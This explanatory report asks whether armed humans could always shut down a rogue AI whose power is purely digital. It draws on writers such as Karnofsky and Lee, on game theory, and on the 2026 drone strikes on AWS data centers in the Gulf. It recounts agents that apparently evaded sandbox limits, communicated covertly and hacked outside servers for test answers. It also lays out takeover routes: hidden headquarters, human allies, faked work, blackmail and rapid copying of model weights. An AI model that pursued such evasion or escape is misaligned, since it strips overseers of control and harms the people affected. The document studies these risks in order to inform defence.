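# Can Armed Humans Always Pull the Plug on a Digitally Powerful AI?

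## The objection and the background it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. One of the oldest arguments against worrying about a takeover, called "the objection" in this report, is that people with weapons and physical access can always stop an AI whose power is only digital. Computers need buildings, electricity and staff, and humans own the buildings, run the power stations and hold the weapons.

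The strongest form of the objection grants that the AI may be cleverer than any person, able to break into any network and richer than most states. But it is still a program, and it runs only while particular chips have power. Those chips sit in buildings with street addresses and visible power lines. Technicians have keys to the buildings, and states can send police or soldiers, whom software cannot fight off. People could also live without data centers, as they did until a few decades ago, though going back would be painful, whereas no AI can run without electricity. On this view, physical force limits whatever an AI can gain by hacking, trading or persuading.

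The size of the AI industry also supports the objection, because something that large is hard to hide from an army. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, visited lithium mines and data centers for a book on how companies make AI. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Crawford calls AI "an enormous material infrastructure" and puts the big technology companies' spending on it at $700 billion for 2026, or about 20 Manhattan Projects in one year. Crawford was talking about social and environmental harm, not military control.

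### What the machines need

A data center is a building full of servers with its own cooling, network links and backup power. Large AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and the biggest need about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. If the grid supply fails, batteries take over at once and last several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators typically have enough fuel on site for one to a few days, after which tanker trucks have to deliver more.

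Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so pumps, chillers and fans have to run constantly. If they stop, the chips overheat and shut themselves down within minutes. Fiber-optic cables connect the site to the outside world. If they are cut, the data center can keep computing, but it can't receive instructions or send anything out. The site also needs technicians, because in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips some part breaks every few hours and has to be replaced. Without staff, a hall may run for days, but it steadily loses capacity.

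Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centers, which they group by area into cloud regions. Engineers divide each region into zones designed to fail separately, so that a fire or a power cut in one zone leaves the others working.

The AI itself is much smaller than any of this. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies that file to suitable hardware can run the model there. Producing the file takes far more computation than running a copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Serving, which means running the finished model, takes only about 2 × N operations for each token the model reads or writes.

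Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One server with eight high-end AI chips would need roughly 60 years to do this. But at one byte per weight, the finished file is about 100 gigabytes, which fits in the same server's memory, so the server could run the model on the day the file arrived. The leading models are larger, and serving millions of customers takes whole data centers, but a single working copy needs only a small fraction of the hardware that trained it.

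Ordinary companies already run strong models this way. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, had to analyze a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), on the company's own machines.

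### What counts as digital power

A rogue AI is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI. The objection is about a rogue AI with purely digital power, a term that is broader than it may seem.

A digitally powerful AI, in the sense used here, can have passwords and accounts and control other computers. It can hold and send money, trade, and pay for goods or services online. It can read or steal information and work out things it hasn't been told. It can also send any kind of message, from an email to a forged order in a familiar voice. It does not have a body or weapon under its own command, such as a factory robot or an armed drone.

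Two cases are borderline. The first is an AI operating a circuit breaker or a valve over a network. This has physical effects, but the AI reaches the device by hacking, so the case belongs under access. The second is a person who does something violent because an AI paid, persuaded or deceived them. The AI's own power is still digital, because it is the person who uses force, and they may refuse.

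Operators would first try to stop such an AI through software, by ending its process, revoking its passwords, or blocking its accounts. If those controls failed, they could attempt a last-resort shutdown, which means stopping the AI by cutting power or network links, or by destroying hardware. The objection is that last-resort shutdown always works.

### From Turing to Trump

The idea of pulling the plug is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that might come to think better than people. He said that even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled.

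Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes the passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) and judges that Turing put little faith in the method. He calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to talk of danger. He answers that a superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it. It would do so even without a fear of death, because being switched off would keep it from achieving whatever objective people had given it.

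The astrophysicist and broadcaster Neil deGrasse Tyson made light of the danger during the 2010s, although the line about unplugging came from a co-host, the science educator Bill Nye. In an episode of Tyson's show StarTalk, Nye pointed out that computers run on electricity and that "someone literally has to shovel the coal". He also asked what would happen if somebody unplugged the supercomputer, according to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on superintelligent robots*. Tyson answered that the machines would control the power grid and would not wait for anyone to plug them in. Even so, Raw Story's *Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson laugh off fears of robot uprising* counts both men among those who saw no pressing problem.

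Tyson came closer to the objection at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. Helen Greiner, a cofounder of the robot maker iRobot, said that a generally intelligent machine would still need mechanical parts and sensors. Tyson concluded that software without the physical means to act is "just a box". The panel was discussing what such a machine would be good for, not takeover. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people would surely build robots good enough to connect it to. InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt* describes a later conference keynote in which Tyson accepted that AI needed some checks but dismissed the idea of mechanical overlords.

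In 2026 Tyson changed position and called for a ban on superintelligence. At that year's museum debate, which Tyson chaired, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the assumption behind the box remark. Soares argued that the dangerous thing to automate is the ability that let humans develop weapons on their own, whereas many people think the main danger lies in handing weapons to an AI. If 10,000 people were put naked on the savanna, he said, their descendants would eventually have nuclear bombs.

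President Donald Trump has made the best-known recent statement of the objection. In April 2026, when an interviewer asked him whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By September he was treating the matter as settled. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he said in a clip quoted in Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). He did not say what the gear was, and he ended by saying "boom" about a robot that people turn out not to like. The same week he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports.

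### Why the question is practical in late 2026

For most of this history the argument was about machines that nobody had built. That changed with agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves by running programs and using websites. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. News of a much larger escape came a day later.

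OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces that escape back to May. OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and for many of the runs it had not enabled internet access or contact between agents. The agents got around both limits by leaving notes for one another in an internal tool for installing software and making the tool send internet requests for them. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alarm on July 5 did not understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the tool, which wiped the notes, and restarted their tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. They were working on a very hard hacking test, and some of them began to look for its answers on other companies' servers. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and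 over the following days agents ran code on dozens of that company's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the attackers out, counted more than 17,000 recorded events in their log and went public on July 16, still not knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19. By then agents had also been attacking its internal networks for nearly a week and had gained full control of a research cluster. Staff began to stop the test runs that day, made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and later quarantined the main model's weights. Most of the agents already had the right answers but kept hacking because they were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test.

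Nobody had to send soldiers, because the company that owned the machines wanted the agents stopped and ordinary software controls were enough once people understood what was going on. OpenAI nevertheless calls the episode a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two representatives cited the breach when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on July 23.

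### Six conditions

No government has yet attempted a last-resort shutdown of a rogue AI, so the evidence has to come from events that resemble part of one, such as a war, a coup or a network failure. These events are easier to compare if we break the objection into the six conditions that must all hold for armed people to stop a rogue AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others. All six would then hold only about 53% of the time. Real conditions are not independent, since people who notice a threat early have more time for every later step, but the calculation shows how reliably each condition must hold for armed people to always succeed.

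1. People recognize the threat. Somebody in a position to act notices that an AI has gone rogue, and believes it, while there is still time to do something.
2. They locate the machines. They find out which servers are running the AI or storing its weights, and in which buildings. There may be many, since strong AI systems run across multiple computers and, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, there is "no single plug to pull".
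3. They decide with authority. A person or body with the legal or political power to order the shutdown gives the order, if necessary against the wishes of the machines' owners or of another state.
4. The order gets through. It reaches the people at the switch, the cable or the gun over channels that still work, and they can tell that it is genuine.
5. They are obeyed. Technicians, police or soldiers carry out the order, and no other group of people stops them.
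6. They cut faster than the AI can move, at a bearable cost. The machines go dark before the AI has copied itself elsewhere, and those who gave the order can accept the loss of everything else that ran on the same machines, such as payments or hospital records.

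## The written debate over force, numbers and allies

Years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, writers argued about what a rogue AI would need besides intelligence. Some said that taking over the world requires workers, factories and raw materials, and that software could not gather them without somebody noticing. Others replied that software could gather them through human helpers before anybody had a good reason to attack it.

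### Permits, factories and recruits

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, made a detailed case for the objection in 2023. Lee argued that intelligence helps anyone who wants to take over the world, but that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. It would also need human technicians to maintain its hardware, because few if any robots could repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server.

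In the discussion under his article, Lee granted the AI a trillion dollars and the mental labor of a million workers, and asked how it would turn them into an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn the factory's purpose. It would also have to recruit a large skilled workforce. The workers would realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce rifles, but a global war also requires heavy weapons, which come from large plants. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

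His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, rather than try to stop anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. He was not sure people would have the discipline to do this. In 2025 he still advised people not to hand much power to AI agents. However, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he added that he did not really believe in superintelligence and that biological threats might justify locking down parts of the physical world.

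Lee's readers found several weak points. One was that keeping AI and robots out of the physical economy would mean giving up much of what they could produce. Another reader pointed out that many people already follow instructions from computers. Warehouse workers pack the items listed on a screen and drivers follow navigation apps, so an AI that took over those systems could move goods and people without anyone knowingly helping it. Lee liked the examples but had trouble seeing how an AI would get from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world.

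The sharpest disagreement was about whether an AI could recruit people. Several readers said that it could earn money at remote jobs and hire people in cities it would never visit. According to a reply under a later article in Understanding AI, this is doubtful because people are most open to persuasion from someone they trust, preferably face to face, and an AI starts without friends or a face. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could persuade strangers to join a cause, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could hire them, since people take paid work, sometimes including violent work, from clients they have never met. Lee's whistleblowers also have to understand what they are helping to build, and someone who rents out a warehouse or delivers a crate may never find out.

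### A headquarters in human names

Lee was answering an argument that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had published in 2022. Karnofsky asked only whether AIs could win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they would. His argument does not require superintelligence. It assumes a great many AIs working together, each about as capable as a skilled person and able to do any job that a person can do remotely.

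He took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first such AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had enough computing power to train the model could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

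These were guesses about 2036, and the answer depends heavily on them. At 2021 prices the training run alone would have cost about $10 trillion. The rule of thumb for today's language models gives a much smaller workforce. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and generating each token takes about 2 × N, so the computation used for training is enough to generate 3 × D tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion tokens, enough for roughly 19,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year. But 19,000 skilled workers working around the clock would still be a formidable organization, and Karnofsky expected AIs to earn money and rent more hardware.

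Karnofsky recognized that AIs would be vulnerable to a power cut however many of them there were. If everyone could see that the AIs had turned hostile, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters," one or more properties where they could run servers, do research and eventually build weapons without interference.

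Human allies could buy the land and rent the servers in their own names. The AIs might offer them money, valuable inventions or good treatment after the takeover, or might deceive or blackmail them. AIs already working inside a company could use security holes to fake the signs of useful work. The company's own server farm would then be the headquarters, and its managers would see only what looked like profitable projects. The AIs might threaten a chief executive or a political leader into cooperating, and a government might agree to shelter them. The headquarters would then grow until attacking it no longer seemed worth the losses, as is true of many small countries today. Outsiders would see an organization hoarding resources and behaving unethically, but might never be sure it was preparing for war.

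Lee said that the step he could not accept was the last one, in which the AIs develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. The obstacles he raised, such as permits and suspicious recruits, are real at that step. They hardly matter earlier, when the AIs rent servers and trade on financial markets, because neither activity requires a factory and thousands of ordinary firms do both. A friendly government would remove most of the later obstacles too, since it issues the permits and commands the police. The weapons Karnofsky describes also include engineered diseases and hacking that disables other people's equipment, and neither requires a robot assembly line.

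The two writers mainly disagree about the quiet stage, when an attack would be easy but the evidence is thin. Lee assumes that once people notice such a project, they will stop it. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a warning that noticing may not lead quickly to stopping. More than six weeks passed between when the first team noticed and the first shutdowns, even though the company owned the machines and needed nobody's permission.

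### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position against a powerful AI to that of an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can't say which move will lose the game but should expect to lose. In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, tested this reasoning in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to see how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. Titotal played against the chess program Stockfish with some of the program's pieces removed.

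Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated Δ points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)). The blogger titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, which works out at one win for titotal in 1.3 million games with all the pieces on the board. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without two bishops, titotal and Stockfish won two games each. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before the first win.

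By the usual count a rook is worth five points and two bishops are worth six, so the last two handicaps look almost equal. But the human's extra rook starts in a corner and usually did little until late in the game, when Stockfish had already won back most of the difference. Soldiers are similarly of little use until they know which building to enter. The weaker player also needs some skill to use an advantage. As a child, titotal didn't know how to use an extra queen, and used to lose even with one to a father who was a strong player.

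The experiment refutes the claim that the cleverer side always wins, but Stockfish was a poor choice for finding out how large the handicap must be. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so when it is a queen down it sets few traps for a human who makes many. The volunteers behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions for playing with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games, with prize money, in which the program started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. The program ran on home computers and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In blitz, where each player has a few minutes, a human with an extra queen now needs to be nearly an International Master, far above titotal's level, to break even against it.

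The human players did much better when they had more time to think. At blitz speed, the program without its rook performed at a rating of 2909 against some of the world's best grandmasters. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, it performed at 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the effect of the slower games at about 600 rating points. People deciding whether to black out a data center may have less time than the players in Jerusalem did.

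Real conflicts differ from chess in ways that help both sides. The blogger titotal notes that they involve secrets, new inventions and people who change sides, all of which favor the more intelligent party. But titotal also writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". If people caught a rogue AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and every army was against it, the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a missing queen in chess.

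Critics answered that a clever AI would not start a fight it expected to lose. It would hide, win allies and gather resources until its odds improved. If its operators caught it in the laboratory, they could stop the program, and by the time stopping it required an army, it would already have copies and allies elsewhere. On this view, soldiers matter only in the short period between those two stages. The length of that period depends on how fast the AI can spread and how much hardware it needs, which the critics asserted without measuring.

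### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British foreign ministry once raised the objection with Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, by asking whether we can just unplug an AI that gets too dangerous. Sourbut answered with six properties that make any system, AI or not, harder to unplug. Each property casts doubt on particular conditions that the objection depends on.

| Property | How it hinders a shutdown | Conditions under pressure |
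|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | People cannot react in time | Recognizing the threat; cutting fast enough |
| Hidden power or aims | People see no reason to act | Recognizing the threat |
| Redundancy | Other machines take over from the ones that stop | Locating the machines; cutting fast enough |
| Dependence | Many people suffer when the system stops | Deciding; bearable cost |
| Defenses, including hacking, propaganda and weapons | Those who act meet resistance, or face threats | Getting the order through; obedience |
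| Replication and growth | New copies appear while people remove old ones | Locating the machines; cutting fast enough |

Much of this can happen without any plotting by an AI. Engineers try to build services that survive any single failure, including somebody pulling out the power cable, and companies want customers to rely on their products. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, as much through people's emotional attachment to AI systems and concern for the systems' welfare as through money.

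Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the argument for an off switch assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that this can be true of a model on known machines with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. The assumptions become doubtful when many copies run in different organizations, or when people and other programs have already acted on what the AI produced. Switching off the original then stops one component, but the wider process continues.

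Sienicki and Sienicki's account also partly supports the objection. An automatic limit can cut a system off at the first warning sign, before people fully understand the problem. This would shorten the chain, since nobody would have to debate an order or carry it to a distant site. However, their list of six factors behind a successful intervention doesn't include communications or obedience as separate factors. These matter little when an engineer stops a program at the next desk, but a great deal when a president orders soldiers into somebody else's building.

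A shutdown broad enough to be safe would also remove AIs that might help people. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario in which people had already shut down the other AIs that might have been able to resist the rogue one. The chess blogger had made the related point that a less intelligent AI working with people might defeat a much cleverer one working against them.

### Deterrence without cities

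Armed people often get their way without firing a shot, because the other side would rather make a deal than fight. If a rogue AI reasoned the same way, the ability to destroy its servers might be enough, but Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that this would work reliably. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have different goals.

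In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of it, and the winner takes the rest. If one side wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. The two values always add up to less than 1, so some peaceful split is better for both sides than war.

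The reasoning fails if the sides disagree about p. Goldstein expects people to be overconfident, and says that those who can only imagine an AI as a docile servant in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. Anyone who fully believes the objection does the same. If people are certain of winning and the AI thinks the odds are even, then with the same losses from war, people will accept nothing below 0.8 and the AI nothing below 0.4. Those demands add up to 1.2, so no deal is possible, and false confidence in the plug could therefore lead to war.

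Trust is a further difficulty, which Goldstein illustrates with the off switch. An AI that accepts a working off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, so it has reason to refuse even a generous offer. People also have reason to act early, because they expect AIs to grow stronger and demand better terms later.

Enemies at war often limit the fighting by stopping at a coastline, holding back nuclear weapons or sparing each other's cities. Each side respects these limits because it expects the other to respect them too, and to retaliate against any breach. Goldstein argues that most of the conditions for this restraint would be missing between people and AIs. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return for its restraint, and its data centers may stand inside human cities, where an attack could kill many residents. An AI with copies elsewhere would also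 lose little if one data center were destroyed, so threatening to destroy it would not be much of a deterrent.

Goldstein's remedies include giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers. These remedies suggest a drawback to Karnofsky's headquarters. A fortified site would protect the AI, but it would also give armed people a known, valuable target to threaten again. A well-informed AI might prefer to stay scattered. Goldstein's model applies less to a rogue AI that its operators find on its first day, since it covers only AIs strong enough to fight a war.

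### Two sums

None of these writers quantifies the objection. If the six conditions are independent and each holds 90% of the time, all six hold together only 53% of the time. For armed people to succeed 95% of the time, each condition would have to hold 99.1% of the time, and for them to always succeed, each would have to hold every time.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If we know only that each condition fails one time in ten, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 40% (if no two ever fail together) to 90% (if all six always fail together).

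An adversary tends to make the conditions fail together, because one break-in can damage several at once. An AI inside a government's network could delete the alarm, read the plan, block the order and send a forged one that cancels it. Suppose the AI has this access in one emergency out of five, and each condition then holds only half the time, while all six always hold in the other four. Each condition still holds 90% of the time overall, and all six hold together in about 80% of emergencies, compared with 53% if they failed independently. But average reliability is a poor guide to the emergencies where the AI has that access, because all six hold in less than 2% of them.

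Shared weaknesses also undermine backups. Two communication channels that each work 90% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if they are independent, but may both fail 10% of the time if they run through the same cloud provider. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against treating safeguards as independent when they share infrastructure, information or AI models.

The 53% therefore shows that several fairly reliable steps can form an unreliable chain. It is not an estimate of humanity's chances, because nobody has measured how likely any of the six conditions is to hold against an intelligent opponent.

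The same arithmetic counts against the AI. Suppose its plan has ten steps, such as stealing a password, opening a bank account, hiring a helper and renting a building, and each step carries a 10% risk that somebody will discover the plan. The chance that the plan stays secret is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This illustrates Lee's argument that long plans involving many people tend to leak. But the AI would choose its steps with care, and if it could reduce the risk to 1% per step, the plan would stay secret about 90% of the time. There may also be more than one rogue AI. If five try independently at the original risk, the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 88%.

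Discovering the AI is also not enough to stop it, because discovery meets only the first of the six conditions. People discover the ten-step plan 65% of the time. If the other five conditions then hold at 90% each, a shutdown works in 59% of those cases, so the chance that people both find the AI and stop it at the first attempt is 38%.

People may get more than one attempt to shut down an AI. If three independent attempts each had a 59% chance of success, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because an AI that survived the first would know that people were trying to shut it down and could copy its weights elsewhere before the next. People also learn between attempts. OpenAI's staff first wiped the agents' message board without knowing what it was, and about two weeks later they began to shut the agents down on purpose.

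## Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers, March 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. This gave the debate about unplugging an AI its first real example of an army attacking a cloud company's computers. The attacks are the clearest evidence for the objection. They put much of AWS's capacity in the two countries out of action, and six months later Amazon gave up on recovering part of it. But most of the customers were running again by then, because they had copies of their data elsewhere or made them in time.

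### The strikes and the damage

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). Another drone exploded near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it. For the first day, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. The company first blamed drones in a notice on March 2, which w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reproduces.

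The notice listed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reports that water rose to more than an inch at one UAE site and over a dozen racks of servers failed. Amazon evacuated its staff, including the people who would normally have replaced broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* adds that cooling systems at the sites suffered mechanical failures.

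An attacker doesn't need to hit the servers to shut down a data center. Chillers and generators stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that losing some of the chillers can take a whole site offline (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The buildings have guards, fences and cameras, but these protect against intruders, not missiles (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

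Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region failed at once. The third kept working, although some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. One zone in Bahrain also failed. By March 3 at least 25 AWS services were down and 34 more were running badly, including rented computers, file storage and databases. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruptions at three large UAE banks, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and two payments firms.

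Iran's attacks continued into April. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again on March 23 (The National, 2026), and a strike on April 1 started another fire there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed the data center, while Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed only a fire, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. An internal Amazon memo obtained by Kantrowitz (2026, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai*) described one zone in each of the Bahrain and UAE regions as "hard down" and another as impaired, and gave no recovery date. A second Bahrain zone failed during April, and the whole region went offline. In the UAE, Amazon stopped billing customers and told them to expect repairs to take several months.

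The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in June, but it collapsed in July, and Iranian state media then claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported that Amazon's services were unaffected because the company had already moved its customers away.

On September 15, Amazon told customers that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) quotes the notices in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones, one of which had run normally in early March, and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

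So people with fairly simple weapons can switch off a modern data center and keep it off for months, though it took them several attempts. The whole region failed a month after the first strike on Bahrain, and Amazon urged customers to leave throughout that month.

### Iran's reasons

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out what part such centers play in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Revolutionary Guard said that AWS hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centers, since they are large and its drones had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely. Asia Times is less sure that the first Bahrain strike was deliberate.

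The American military uses AWS and, according to Kahn, runs Anthropic's Claude model there for some intelligence work. Nobody has shown publicly that it used the damaged buildings for this work, or that the strikes interrupted any military task. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, although the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material. If Gorman is right, the strikes did much more harm to Gulf banks than to the American military.

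The Guard gave different justifications for later strikes. It presented the April attack as punishment for assassinations and, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*, said it had warned of such a response beforehand. It said the July attack was retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran.

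### Zones, regions and copies

The zones of an AWS region lie within 100 kilometers of one another to keep the signal delay between them short. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message to another zone and the reply take at most about one millisecond in total. A bank's database can therefore wait for a second zone to confirm each change before treating it as saved, so that if one building burns down, the other has every saved change.

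Frankfurt is more than 4,000 kilometers from Bahrain, and the same exchange would take at least 40 milliseconds. A program that saves a thousand changes one after another would wait 40 seconds instead of one. Customers who want a copy in another region usually let it lag slightly behind, and they must request and pay for it. Data residency rules, which require data to stay in a particular country, may bar some customers from doing so. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that companies under these rules must choose between a fine and the risk of losing everything to a missile.

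An enemy that knows where a region's zones are can hit all of them in one campaign, whereas accidents rarely strike two in the same week. Amazon said in September that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

Data copies stored outside the region were safe. From the first days, Amazon told customers to restore their backups in the United States, Europe or Asia and to redirect their traffic there. Careem and Hubpay were soon working again. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another region and filled the gaps by hand from files on its office systems, so an attacker trying to erase the website would have had to destroy those files too. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by September, Amazon said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, either from backups or by copying whatever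 they could still reach.

Each building destroyed reduces a service's capacity, but an attacker trying to eliminate a file makes no lasting progress until the last copy is gone. If each strike independently has a 90% chance of destroying the copy it is aimed at, the chance of destroying all the copies is 73% with three copies and 35% with ten. AWS alone has 39 regions, and with one copy in each the chance is below 2%. The chance is zero if the attacker doesn't know about one of the copies.

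Copying a model also takes much less time than Iran needed to take Amazon's Bahrain data centers offline, which was a month. The 100-gigabyte model described earlier would take 80 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Larger models and slower connections would stretch this to minutes or hours. A later section covers how an AI might get copies into many countries and how people could hunt them down.

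Running a copy of an AI is harder than storing one. In its memo, Amazon told its own services in the Gulf to shrink as far as possible so that customers would have enough capacity to move out. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity for AI is scarce. If an AI needed thousands of chips, a stored copy might survive the loss of a data center but have nowhere to run at full strength. Armed force could then keep the AI weak even if it could not get rid of it.

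### How far the case carries over

Iran met most of the six conditions with little trouble. It attacked a known company on a declared list of targets, so nobody had to recognize a hidden threat. Data centers are large and hard to hide. The Revolutionary Guard did not need Amazon's consent or a court order, and its orders reached crews who carried them out. Iran could also accept the disruption more easily because the banks that lost service were in other countries. A government that bombed or blacked out data centers at home would cut off its own banks.

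However, Amazon was working against the attackers. It wanted its customers' programs to survive and told customers how to move them elsewhere. If a rogue AI were running on its machines, Amazon would presumably want to stop it, and could close the AI's accounts in all 39 regions remotely. Chan observes that past software faults at AWS caused outages around the world, while the drones caused only local ones. A cooperative owner can switch off far more than an air force can. But once software controls have failed, the owner may be able to provide little more than the data centers' addresses and floor plans.

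The strikes therefore support only the narrower claim that armed people can destroy any particular data center they can find and reach. Whether that stops an AI depends on where else the AI is, and destroying one data center doesn't reveal that.

### Threatening data centers before the AI exists

Some strategists would use this kind of force earlier, while a dangerous AI is still in training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

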